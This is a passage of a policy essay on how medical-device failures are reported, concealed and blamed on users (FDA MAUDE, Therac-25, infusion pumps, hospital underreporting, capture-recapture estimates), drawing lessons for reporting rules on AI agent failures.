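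MAUDE, the public database, held less than 1% of the surgical stapler reports for 2016. KFF Health News, whose 2019 investigation brought the programme to wide attention, found 84 stapler injuries and malfunctions in MAUDE for that year. The internal database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports for the same year.

A few months after that investigation, the FDA ended the programme and published about 5.7 million of the reports. It still accepts summaries of many malfunctions, but now puts them in its public database, MAUDE. Companies in the old programme had the FDA's permission, so they could meet every reporting duty without their customers learning of the problems they reported. A law on AI agent failures therefore must specify who may read the reports as well as who must file them.

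### When reporting pays

Suppose that disclosing a failure costs a company an amount C, in lost sales, repairs and so on. If the company conceals the failure, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability p. In that case it bears the cost C after all, plus a penalty F. The average cost of concealment is then p(C + F). Reporting costs no more than that only if C ≤ p(C + F), which rearranges to:

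F ≥ C(1 − p)/p

Take an invented company that would lose $100 million by disclosing a failure and has a 20% chance of discovery if it stays silent. The penalty has to be at least $400 million. Concealment then costs 20% of $500 million on average, which is the same $100 million that disclosure would cost. The less likely discovery is, the faster the necessary penalty grows:

| Chance of discovery | Minimum penalty if disclosure costs $100 million |
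|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 10% | $900 million |
| 5% | $1,900 million |

Real penalties are hard to test in this way because companies do not publish what disclosure would have cost them. For Olympus, the $33 million gross profit on the misbranded scopes is a rough value for C, assuming that full reporting would have ended those sales. Olympus later paid $85 million, which was $52 million more than disclosure would have cost it. On these figures, reporting was cheaper only if the chance of discovery was above 39%. Although the payment was more than two and a half times the profit, as the Justice Department pointed out, a company that expected a one-in-four chance of discovery would still have gained on average by staying silent. If full reporting would have ended only some of those sales, C was lower and the penalty was a stronger deterrent than this suggests.

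Guidant's $92.4 million penalty was about one and a half times its aneurysm business's 2002 sales. But Guidant's total sales that year were $3.2 billion, and it told investors that the lawsuits following the plea would not materially affect its operations. Some penalties have been much smaller. Dentsply, one of the three companies with the most late reports in the study by Everhart and colleagues, paid $600,000 in 2003 to settle civil claims over a dental cement. According to the FDA, dentists had complained of fractured teeth and other injuries, and Dentsply had filed no reports about them.

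Philips's two big settlements total about $1.6 billion, roughly twice its 2020 operating profit from ventilators, CPAP machines and other devices. Most of that money is compensation, not a penalty for withholding reports, and Philips would probably have owed some of it even if it had disclosed the problem early. The case also shows that C can grow. More machines with the foam went into people's homes each year that Philips stayed silent, so the eventual recall was much larger than one in 2016 would have been.

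The formula leaves out several other losses. Lawsuits can cost far more than any fine. A company can also lose its reputation. Philips's shares lost about two-thirds of their value after the recall, according to Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026), though the defect itself would have caused part of that fall. Guidant also risked exclusion from Medicare, which could have hurt a maker of heart devices far more than the fine.

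The people who decide may also have different interests from the company. A manager who keeps a product on sale may collect the bonus and leave before anyone discovers the failure, and the shareholders then pay for it. Personal liability, like Yabe's, changes the manager's incentives in a way that a larger corporate fine does not.

A high penalty can discourage a company from owning up later. Once a company has broken the law by staying silent, it will certainly pay C + F if it confesses. If it stays silent, it will pay that amount only if someone finds out. Regulators can counter this by reducing the penalty for companies that come forward. They can also make discovery more likely by protecting or rewarding employees who speak up. Seven employees exposed Guidant, and a whistleblower's lawsuit started the Dentsply case. US law entitles the person who brings such a suit to a share of the money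 recovered.

All this assumes that someone at the company weighs the consequences. That assumption fits EVT, which gave an inspector a false list, better than Philips, where staff may never have connected the complaints. A heavy penalty might lead a company like Philips to search its files more thoroughly, but it might equally lead staff to write less down.

These cases show that companies withhold reports, but not how often. The public knows about them because employees wrote letters, patients fell ill in clusters or a company announced a recall. Successful concealment leaves no court record, and prosecutors prefer cases with serious harm and good evidence of what managers knew. Guidant, Olympus and Philips could therefore be rare exceptions among thousands of manufacturers or the known examples of a common practice. For the same reason, nobody can calculate p, the share of concealed failures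 that are eventually discovered. To estimate it, auditors would have to pick manufacturers at random and compare the complaints in their files with the reports they sent to the FDA.

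## Blame placed on users: Therac-25 and infusion pumps

A company can report a failure promptly and in detail but still give the wrong cause. Blaming the user is often convenient for the manufacturer, because if the product worked as designed, it doesn't need to be recalled and the manufacturer may not owe compensation. Users who suspect the product then have to prove it was at fault, usually without access to its design. Hospitals that used the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, faced this problem.

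### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses at four hospitals in the United States and Canada. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, made the machine and had installed eleven. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), but could not obtain details of how AECL developed and tested the software.

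The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which hit a target that a turntable moved into its path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could burn through the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that prevented this, but in the Therac-25, AECL left most of that protection to software.

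The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. AECL later told the FDA that it had received no report of the accident before the patient sued, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

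After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the change had reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet it admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause.

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. AECL answered the hospital's letter with two pages of technical arguments that an overdose was impossible. It said that neither a malfunction nor "any operator error" could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff stopped investigating the machine and recorded the cause as unknown. The physicist later wrote that they had ruled out the machine because of AECL's safety claim. AECL's first response was therefore more to deny the overdoses than to blame operators.

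### How a physicist changed the finding

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep her other entries. The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine stopped again.

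The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was not working. He died of complications five months later.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL staff telling him that they knew of no overexposures, although the company knew about the one at Hamilton. AECL suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital began using the machine again on 7 April.

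Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The patient died within three weeks. This time Hager took the machine out of service and asked the operator to show him exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner wrote that, after many attempts, the two reproduced the malfunction and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the entries. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

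The fault was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program finish. One part took about eight seconds to set up the beam for X-rays. If the operator changed the entry to electrons during that time, this part could fail to register the change while another moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient then received the strong beam without the target or the filter that normally weakened it.

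Hager reproduced the fault because he had the machine, an operator with a good memory and a reason to keep trying. AECL's engineers may have believed their own tests, but they had typed too slowly to trigger the fault. An AI agent's failure is even harder to reproduce, because a model can act differently when given the same instructions again, so the original transcript matters more. Therac-25 users asked AECL for the source code and for a printed record that would help diagnose faults. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's representative replied that the company would not release the code and that the computer had too little memory for such a record.

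### Was the operator to blame?

In the Tyler overdoses, the operator typed the wrong letter and, in the first case, resumed treatment after a malfunction message, so an investigator could have classified the overdoses as operator error. But AECL had made fast entry possible after operators complained that entering each treatment took too long. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

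The best evidence that the machine's design mattered more than the operators' typing came from Chicago, where students were learning radiotherapy on the older Therac-20. The machine blew fuses whenever a new class arrived. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries triggered the same software error as in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the students' mistakes blew fuses but hurt nobody.

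AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986, after the Texas health department had already done so. The same day it sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape the switch open. The FDA declared the machine defective. It also demanded a new notice, because the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and AECL promptly sent one. When users complained that AECL had given them incomplete information, its representative said that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet".

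Another software fault caused the sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987. The program skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. The operator pressed a button at one of those moments, which nobody could reasonably call a use error. The FDA then asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and AECL eventually added hardware protection.

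Leveson and Turner wanted investigators to consider every factor that contributed to an accident. They argued that almost any cause, including a designer's mistake, could count as human error, and that "software error" explains nearly as little. Nearly 25 years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that operators had been blamed for later radiotherapy accidents even when they could not see or react to error messages.

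### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers conducted 87 recalls in those years. The FDA put 14 of them in its most serious class, for products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) gave the number of deaths as more than 500, while Stobbe's *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps* (2010) put it at more than 700. It is not clear from either figure how many of those deaths the pumps caused.

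The FDA accepted that users had caused some of the events, but concluded that many were related to poor design and engineering, which could cause harm directly or "contribute to user error". The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump, so they could not all be the fault of one careless company. The FDA also admitted that its case-by-case response had been inadequate. It proposed that manufacturers test their pumps in the settings where people would use them, and offered to analyse their software for errors.

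In one case, a fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register one keystroke as several. A nurse who typed 10 could end up with a setting of 100. If the nurse did not notice the extra zero, the incident report would probably describe a tenfold typing error.

Other pumps recorded keystrokes correctly but made it easy for users to make mistakes. *Using the FDA MAUDE and Medical Device Recall Databases to Design Better* (Liebel, Daugherty and colleagues, 2020) examined 65 reports of use errors with infusion pumps. In 39 of them (60%), the user had entered the wrong dose or flow rate. Some users entered 30 instead of 3.0, and others confused millilitres per hour with millilitres per 24 hours. The researchers suggested enlarging the decimal point and making users choose the units themselves.

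### One overdose under both readings

*A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events* (Amoore, 2014) describes a newborn baby who was receiving drugs from several syringe pumps. A nurse set one pump to deliver diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 0.1 mL per hour but did not start it. Two minutes later the pump sounded an alarm. The nurse reached over to silence it and accidentally pressed a nearby key, which also silenced the alarm but added 10 mL per hour to the rate. When the nurse later pressed start, the pump ran at 10.1 mL per hour, about 100 times the intended rate and enough to deliver ten hours' worth of the drug in six minutes.

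| Step | Use error | Design error |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing the alarm | The nurse pressed the wrong key | The two keys were close together, and the pump's position made the nurse stretch |
| Hearing the alarm stop | The nurse assumed that the right key had worked | Both keys silenced the alarm, so the wrong one seemed to work |
| Starting the pump | The nurse did not check the rate | The pump apparently gave no warning that the rate had risen a hundredfold |
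| Preventing a repeat | Train staff to check the rate before starting | Separate the keys and require confirmation of large increases |

Both columns are accurate. Amoore listed the position of the keys, the layout of the equipment, the wrong setting and the missing check as causes. A check by the nurse would have prevented the overdose, but busy staff will sometimes miss one. Moving the keys would protect every patient on that model of pump, whoever was on duty. The hospital was also partly responsible if it had placed the pump where the nurse could not easily reach it.

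How a manufacturer explains an incident affects what the regulator learns. If a colleague had noticed the rate in time, a US manufacturer that blamed only the nurse would not have had to report the incident, under the FDA's exception for user error, but one that recognised the problem with the keys might have had to.

The FDA's *Human Factors* counts errors "due to a poorly designed device" as use errors too, but Liebel and colleagues pointed out that MAUDE reports often contain wording that blames the user.

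### Why findings lean towards the user

The device involved in an incident is often lost before anyone can examine it. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device* (Ahrari, Healy and colleagues, 2023) studied 715 reports about Angio-Seal, a device that closes the hole in an artery after a catheter procedure. The manufacturer had received only 199 of the devices (27.8%) for analysis. In *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2025), a manager at a device company complained that hospitals sometimes throw the product away. The company then has to judge the event from a description, which may come from someone who did not see it.

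If the manufacturer does get the device back, its own staff usually analyse it. When they find no fault, they may conclude that the user caused the problem. Liebel and colleagues suggested that researchers make a similar assumption: if a report mentions no malfunction or manufacturing problem, the device probably worked properly. This assumption is sensible for designers looking for improvements, but it is weak evidence about the cause of a particular event; AECL's engineers also found no fault in the Therac-25 in Tyler.

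Manufacturers' reports do not always blame users, however. Ahrari and colleagues attributed only 1.1% of the Angio-Seal events to operator error. Their largest category was "unrecognized use of a damaged device", at 43.4%. This label implies that the doctor was partly responsible for not noticing the damage, but doesn't specify whether it happened in the factory, in transit or in the doctor's hands. Ahrari and colleagues thought that operators might have broken some of the devices, in which case 1.1% is too low.

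Standard cause codes can also shift responsibility towards users. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed a set of codes mainly so that manufacturers and regulators could share data. Amoore pointed out that the codes' "Use Error" category includes maintenance, procurement, disinfection and training. Amoore described a defibrillator that switched off while staff were trying to revive a patient. Its battery was five years old, and the hospital had not checked it regularly. Counting poor maintenance as use error would put this case in the same category as a doctor pressing the wrong button, although the people using the defibrillator may have done nothing wrong.

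Amoore conceded that the grouping may make sense to a manufacturer, for whom everything after the sale counts as use. But a hospital that wants to prevent a repeat needs to know whether to train its staff or replace its batteries. Amoore proposed a separate "infrastructure" category for maintenance, procurement and layout, and wanted to reserve "user error" for the operator's actions. The FDA's database has a "Use of Device Problem" category, which reporters also apply to devices that contain AI.

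Studies based on such reports can make the bias look like independent evidence. Attia (2025), in *Prevalence and root causes of operating room fires in the United States*, examined 45 reports of fires involving lights and their cables, and concluded that such fires were "primarily due to operator error". The counts do not support this:

| Cause | Fires | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | 19 | 42.2% |
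| Operator error | 17 | 37.8% |
| Defective device | 8 | 17.8% |
| Both | 1 | 2.2% |

Operator error is the leading cause only if fires of undetermined cause are left out. If most of those came from defective devices, defects would be the leading cause. The 17 operator errors also include three cases of poor maintenance and four in which staff failed to notice damaged or missing parts. The person who neglected the device or missed the fault in these cases may not have been the surgeon using it.

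Attia noted that several earlier studies had also found operator error to be common. But most of them used MAUDE too, and one relied on cases that manufacturers had reviewed. Since manufacturers file nearly all the reports in MAUDE, agreement between these studies may show only that manufacturers often blame operators. To test whether the manufacturers are right, researchers would need the devices, usage logs or statements from people who were present.

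### When hospitals blame the device

Hospitals and nurses also have reasons to blame the device. If a nurse set the wrong dose, the hospital may face a lawsuit and the nurse may face discipline, whereas both can blame the manufacturer if the pump failed. Mishali and colleagues interviewed 31 people in Israel in 2024: 17 from healthcare institutions, ten from device companies and four from the health ministry. A head nurse in an operating room said the company denies fault, "just like I say it's not me, it's the device".

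The head of a device company said that hospitals often avoid reporting user errors and have an incentive to blame the product. A ministry official said that companies almost always blame the staff, and that the cases in which a company admitted a product fault could be counted "on two hands". Another ministry official said that hospitals become more guarded when they fear legal action. Either side can therefore give a one-sided account, and a regulator that hears only from the manufacturer will miss the hospital's version.

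One deputy hospital director estimated that human error causes 80% of events. The estimate deserves some weight because it goes against the hospital's interest, but the director called it "the 80/20 rule", which sounds more like a rule of thumb than a count. The interviews cannot show how often either side is right, and the researchers chose the participants for their roles. Israel has also not yet put its 2012 medical devices law into effect, so companies and hospitals there work under weaker rules than those in the United States.

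Some use errors are real, even by Amoore's broad standard. In one of his cases, someone set a pump to its maximum rate to clear air bubbles from the tube, then connected it to the patient and started it without resetting the rate. Amoore listed only operator causes for that event. He also analysed an anonymous database of 1,404 incidents, using a method that counted poor ergonomics as a device problem. For infusion devices, more than 40% of the causes were unknown, and operator failure made up most of the rest. So a manufacturer that blames the user may well be right, but nobody can tell from its verdict alone.

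### Moral crumple zones and contracts

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

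Elish's term would have fit the Tyler operator well if AECL had blamed her, because she could restart the beam but nothing on her screen showed that doing so was dangerous. It fits the nurse with the diamorphine pump less well, because the nurse could have checked the rate. The term is a useful warning about where blame tends to fall, but investigators still have to establish what the operator knew and could have done. The same question arises when a company deploys its own AI agent, as when Amazon attributed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro to "user error".

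A vendor can also shift responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) examines contracts for health software such as electronic patient records. These contracts made hospitals and clinicians liable for harm even if a software fault contributed to it and staff had followed the vendor's instructions. Vendors argued that clinicians are trained professionals who should catch the software's mistakes. That argument is reasonable for an absurd dose, but much less so for an error clinicians cannot see, such as a missing allergy warning. Some contracts also restricted what customers could disclose about faults, so one hospital might not learn of a problem that another had already found.

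US law has since dealt with the secrecy more than the liability. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and a 2020 federal rule implementing it bar developers of certified health software from restricting most communication about its usability, its security and users' experiences with it. A doctor can now warn other hospitals about a confusing screen, for example. Neither the act nor the rule bans hold-harmless clauses in general, so a hospital may still have to pay for harm the software causes. The act also excluded many electronic patient records from the legal definition of a medical device, so their makers have no duty to report failures to the FDA under Part 803.

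## Mandatory and voluntary reporting by hospitals and clinicians

Hospital staff often see a device fail before its manufacturer hears of it, so their reports could include what manufacturers leave out. In 1984, US hospitals had no duty to report device problems to the FDA. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems with ten devices that year. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) concluded that hospitals had not reported 99% of these problems to the FDA.

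About 9% of the problems had injured someone, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death. Staff reported 51% of the problems to someone outside the hospital, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and made 83% of those reports orally. They were more likely to report a design flaw than a user's mistake, and were also likely to report a problem if the device was under a warranty or service contract. They reported less than half of the problems that had injured a patient. This pattern suggests that staff reported mainly to get the device fixed. Slightly more than half of those surveyed did not know that the FDA had a voluntary reporting programme.

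### Two legal duties with different results

Before December 1984, when manufacturers became legally required to report, the FDA received about 2,500 voluntary reports a year, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (February 1989). From 1987 to 1990, manufacturers filed about 19,000 a year. This increase is good evidence that a legal duty can raise reporting. But GAO's *Medical Devices* (November 1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. GAO could not tell how many of the others were breaking the rule, and some may have had nothing to report.

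GAO had expected that requiring manufacturers to report would help only slightly with problems in hospitals, because manufacturers cannot report what hospitals don't tell them. Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries starting in late 1991. The Congressional Budget Office predicted about 40,000 additional reports a year, but from 1992 to 1995 the FDA received about 3,200 a year from hospitals and similar facilities, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997).

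Some of the shortfall arose because the Act required hospitals to send injury reports to manufacturers. Manufacturers' own reports rose to about 70,600 a year in 1991–94, and hospitals may have prompted many of them. But the FDA did not yet require manufacturers to say where a complaint came from, and nearly a third of their reports from 1992 to 1994 concerned silicone breast implants. The Act's effect on the total is therefore unclear.

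Deaths are a better test, because hospitals had to report them directly to the FDA. From 1992 to 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and hospitals reported 978. The gap somewhat overstates hospitals' failures. Manufacturers had to pass on every death a health professional reported to them, even if they believed their device had played no part, while hospitals had to report only deaths they connected with a device. Still, the FDA concluded in 1993 that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding" by hospitals.

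Misunderstanding of the reporting duty was common. In a survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew about it. At least 57% of the reports that facilities sent the FDA were ones the Act did not require, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate concealment. The FDA did not issue its final rule until December 1995, so for four years hospitals had only non-binding guidance on the details. It also had few investigators for more than 70,000 facilities. Fear of liability, particularly for user errors, gave some staff a reason to keep quiet even if they knew the law.

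In 1995, 40% of the death and injury reports that hospitals were required to send the FDA arrived late. The share was still 39% in 2007, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders in its coverage of an audit by the health department's inspector general.

In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals where it knew of problems with contaminated duodenoscopes or with morcellators, surgical tools that can spread undetected cancer. RAPS (2016) named Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Brigham and Women's in Boston among those that lacked written procedures and had failed to report events. The agency faulted 12 hospitals for not disclosing injuries or deaths (KFF Health News, *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*). The FDA did not choose these hospitals at random, but Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, wrote that they were "not unique" (The Cancer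 Letter, *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths*). The FDA later told The Cancer Letter that the hospitals were willing to address the violations and that it saw no need for further action.

The duty on manufacturers produced many more reports, while the duty on hospitals produced few that the FDA could see. One likely reason is that manufacturers have regulatory staff and need the FDA's permission to sell their products, whereas most hospitals have never had much to fear from the agency. Companies that deploy AI agents will probably resemble hospitals, because there will be many of them and few will have anyone whose job is to report failures.

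### Who files, and who stays silent

Kavanagh, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Reporter's Occupation and Source of Adverse Device Event Reports*, counted all 7,766,737 records in MAUDE from 1997 to 2018:

| Who submitted the record to the FDA | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 7,504,512 | 96.62% |
| Voluntary reporters | 115,611 | 1.49% |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | 110,863 | 1.43% |
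| Distributors | 35,751 | 0.46% |

Hospitals are legally required to report, yet they filed slightly fewer records than voluntary reporters. This raises questions about whether the regulation works, as Kavanagh and colleagues noted, but hospitals' share of records would be low even if every hospital complied, because injury reports go to the manufacturer.

Doctors were the original source of nearly 1.4 million of the records. Manufacturers submitted 98.97% of those, and doctors sent only 6,794 directly to the FDA. Patients, relatives and friends sent 33,276. Many doctors evidently report problems to the company, which then writes the version that the FDA reads. Kavanagh and colleagues warned that nothing guarantees a company will pass on the doctor's account without significant redaction, though they did not measure how often companies cut anything.

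Surveys suggest that many clinicians who encounter problems with devices never report any. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues (2026) pooled 19 studies of health professionals. About 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device (95% confidence interval 35% to 56%), and 17% had ever reported one (12% to 24%). If everyone who had reported an event had also encountered one, about 38% of those who had encountered an event had ever reported any.

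These averages are rough because the studies' results differed widely, and about 96% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (I²). Eighteen of the 19 studies came from India and one from Saudi Arabia, so the averages may not apply to US hospitals. They do suggest that unwillingness is not the main obstacle to reporting. Of the respondents, 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer, but 42% did not know about the reporting programme and only 19% had attended training.

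*Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* (Alsohime, Temsah and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 297 intensive-care nurses at one Saudi hospital. In the previous year, 198 of them had experienced a sudden malfunction, a term that included user errors, and 44 had ever reported one. The researchers inferred that about 78% of events may go unreported. But they counted nurses rather than events, so a nurse who saw ten failures and reported one would count as someone who reports. The share of unreported events could therefore be well above 78%.

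### Israel and the United States

Israel relies less on legal duties than the United States because its medical devices law is not yet in force. When companies register a product, they must still promise to report adverse events. Hospitals mostly report through a general patient-safety procedure, and some report device problems to the regulator voluntarily. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2026) found in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* that the number of reports rose from 406 in 2013 to 874 in 2024.

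The FDA receives over two million reports a year, nearly 70 times as many as Israel after adjusting for population. The two totals count different things, so the gap doesn't prove that mandatory reporting works better. The Israeli total includes manufacturers' safety notices, which made up 21% to 33% of reports, and the American total can include the same event several times. Malfunctions account for 65.3% of US reports but only 8% to 10% of adverse events in Israel. Israeli companies may not report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and Israeli officials may classify temporary harm as an injury when American reporters would not.

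Shares are as misleading as totals. Hospitals file a larger share of reports in Israel than in the United States partly because companies file so few reports there. Israeli hospitals account for 3.3% to 8.6% of reports and voluntary reporters for 1.5% to 3.9%, compared with about 0.5% and 0.7% in the United States by Mishali and colleagues' count. In 2024, the Israeli hospitals' 5% amounted to only about 44 reports.

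A country may have many reports because its reporting is thorough or because its devices fail often. The better system captures a larger share of the failures that occur, but neither database records the total number of failures. To estimate that total, researchers need a second source of information about the same events.

### Checking MAUDE against registries

A clinical registry is one possible source of the rates that MAUDE cannot provide, because hospitals enter patients who have a particular procedure whether or not anything goes wrong. In *Comparison of adverse event and device problem rates*, Galper, Beery and colleagues (2018) compared MAUDE with the Transcatheter Valve Therapy (TVT) Registry, which tracks heart valve procedures done through a catheter. They used a language-processing program to extract events from MAUDE reports for December 2011 to December 2014.

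MAUDE and the registry agreed closely. R², which would be 1 if the registry's figures perfectly predicted MAUDE's, was 0.86 for aortic valve replacement and 0.77 for the MitraClip. Only their bleeding rates differed significantly. Both also showed more patients needing pacemakers in 2014, which is consistent with the approval of the CoreValve replacement valve that year.

This is encouraging for anyone who uses MAUDE to learn which complications are common, but it does not show that MAUDE is complete. The researchers compared "proportional event rates", according to their own account in Science Trends, *A Natural Language Processing Technique To Detect Ineffective Or Harmful Medical Devices*, and did not match individual cases. If manufacturers reported one in ten events of every kind, the proportions would match even though 90% of the events were missing. According to KFF Health News, the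 FDA accepted hundreds of TVT death reports on spreadsheets that it kept internally, so some deaths in the registry may never have entered MAUDE.

Underreporting can also vary between products. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses an analysis of inappropriate shocks from two types of implanted defibrillator. For the type with a wire under the skin, MAUDE had shock reports equal to 3.5% of the devices distributed, about 17 times the 0.2% for the type with a wire through a vein into the heart. Trials and large registries had found similar shock rates for both. Doctors probably knew how to deal with shocks from the older, through-the-vein type and so did not report them.

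Registries are also incomplete, so they can't be treated as a full record of what happened. *Device infections related to cardiac resynchronization therapy in clinical practice* compared one university hospital's records with a national device registry. Of 171 patients with a pacemaker or defibrillator that coordinates the two sides of the heart, 59 had a major complication within a year, but the registry recorded only nine. It recorded none of the five deaths related to infected devices.

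### Estimating what nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists of events can give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that a vendor reports n₁ failures of its AI agent, deployers independently report n₂, and m failures appear on both lists. Among the deployers' failures, the vendor reported a share of m/n₂. If those failures are typical, the vendor also reported about that share of all N failures, so n₁/N = m/n₂. Rearranging gives:

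N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if a vendor reports 60 failures, deployers report 40, and 12 are on both lists, then the vendor reported 12 of the 40 failures that deployers reported, or 30%. If it also reported 30% of all failures, there were 200 in total. The two lists together contain 88 different failures (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 that nobody reported.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

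| Failures on both lists | Estimated total | Vendor's estimated reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | 15% |
| 12 | 200 | 30% |
| 24 | 100 | 60% |

With only 12 shared failures, chance alone leaves a wide margin of error, from about 115 to 285 failures by the standard approximation. A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes independence, meaning that being on one list makes a failure no more or less likely to be on the other. There are several reasons this assumption might not hold.

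If deployers tell the vendor about failures and the vendor then reports them, the two lists will overlap too much, so the estimated total will be too low and the vendor will look more open than it is. Severe failures have the same effect because both parties are likely to notice them. In the extreme case, there might be another 300 minor failures that neither party ever reports. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 500 and the vendor would have reported 12% of failures, not 30%.

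The estimated total can also be too high. If the vendor and deployers each report mostly failures they can blame on the other, few failures will be on both lists, which inflates the estimate and makes the vendor look more secretive than it is. Poor record-keeping has the same effect if nobody recognises that two reports describe one event. A vendor might write "unexpected tool call" where the deployer wrote "deleted customer files", so both reports need a shared identifier or at least an exact time.

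The device rules make the first kind of error likely, because hospitals must send their reports to the manufacturer. But the rules also allow a simpler check. Under FDA's *Instructions for Completing the Medical Device Reporting Annual User Facility Report*, hospitals must send the agency a yearly summary of the events they reported to it or to manufacturers. The FDA could compare that summary with the manufacturer's own reports to see which events the manufacturer left out.

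Too many of the summaries have been missing for that. GAO found in 1997 that 713 of the 2,075 facilities that had reported individual events had not filed the summaries, which were then due twice a year. The inspector general identified at least 526 facilities that owed a summary for 2006, but the FDA could produce only 220, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*.

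### What confidential reporting adds

A hospital's report may expose a mistake by one of its own nurses, and a legal duty to report does little to make that easier. Confidential schemes try to remove the danger to people who report. US aviation has had one since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report hazards and their own errors. The space agency NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If someone breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

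The closest equivalent for US devices is MedSun, a network of about 300 hospitals. The FDA set it up after Congress asked the agency in 1997 to plan for reporting by a representative subset of facilities. GAO had suggested something similar in 1986. MedSun keeps reporters' identities confidential, but its staff can ask them for missing details. Hospitals both inside and outside the network still have their ordinary duty to report.

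Since 2004, Danish law has barred employers from disciplining health workers for reporting an adverse event, and the report cannot lead to legal action against them. According to Alsohime and colleagues, reports rose by more than 80% within two years. The protection probably contributed to the rise, but reports would also increase as staff learned that the new system existed.

Confidential schemes are good at collecting near misses and honest accounts of mistakes, including mistakes that bad product design made more likely. They are much less useful for judging a company. Volunteers choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a product fails, and a regulator that has promised not to punish anyone can't fine a company based on a report. Mandatory reporting suits deaths and serious harm better, because it sets a deadline and makes failing to report an offence.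 It works best when the regulator can check the reports against another source, which was seldom possible with hospitals.

An AI vendor's engineers, like nurses, may know about errors that their employer would prefer not to publicise, and a confidential scheme could collect their accounts. The organisers would have to match each account to the vendor's mandatory reports before removing names, dates and customers, because nobody could tell afterwards which incident it described.

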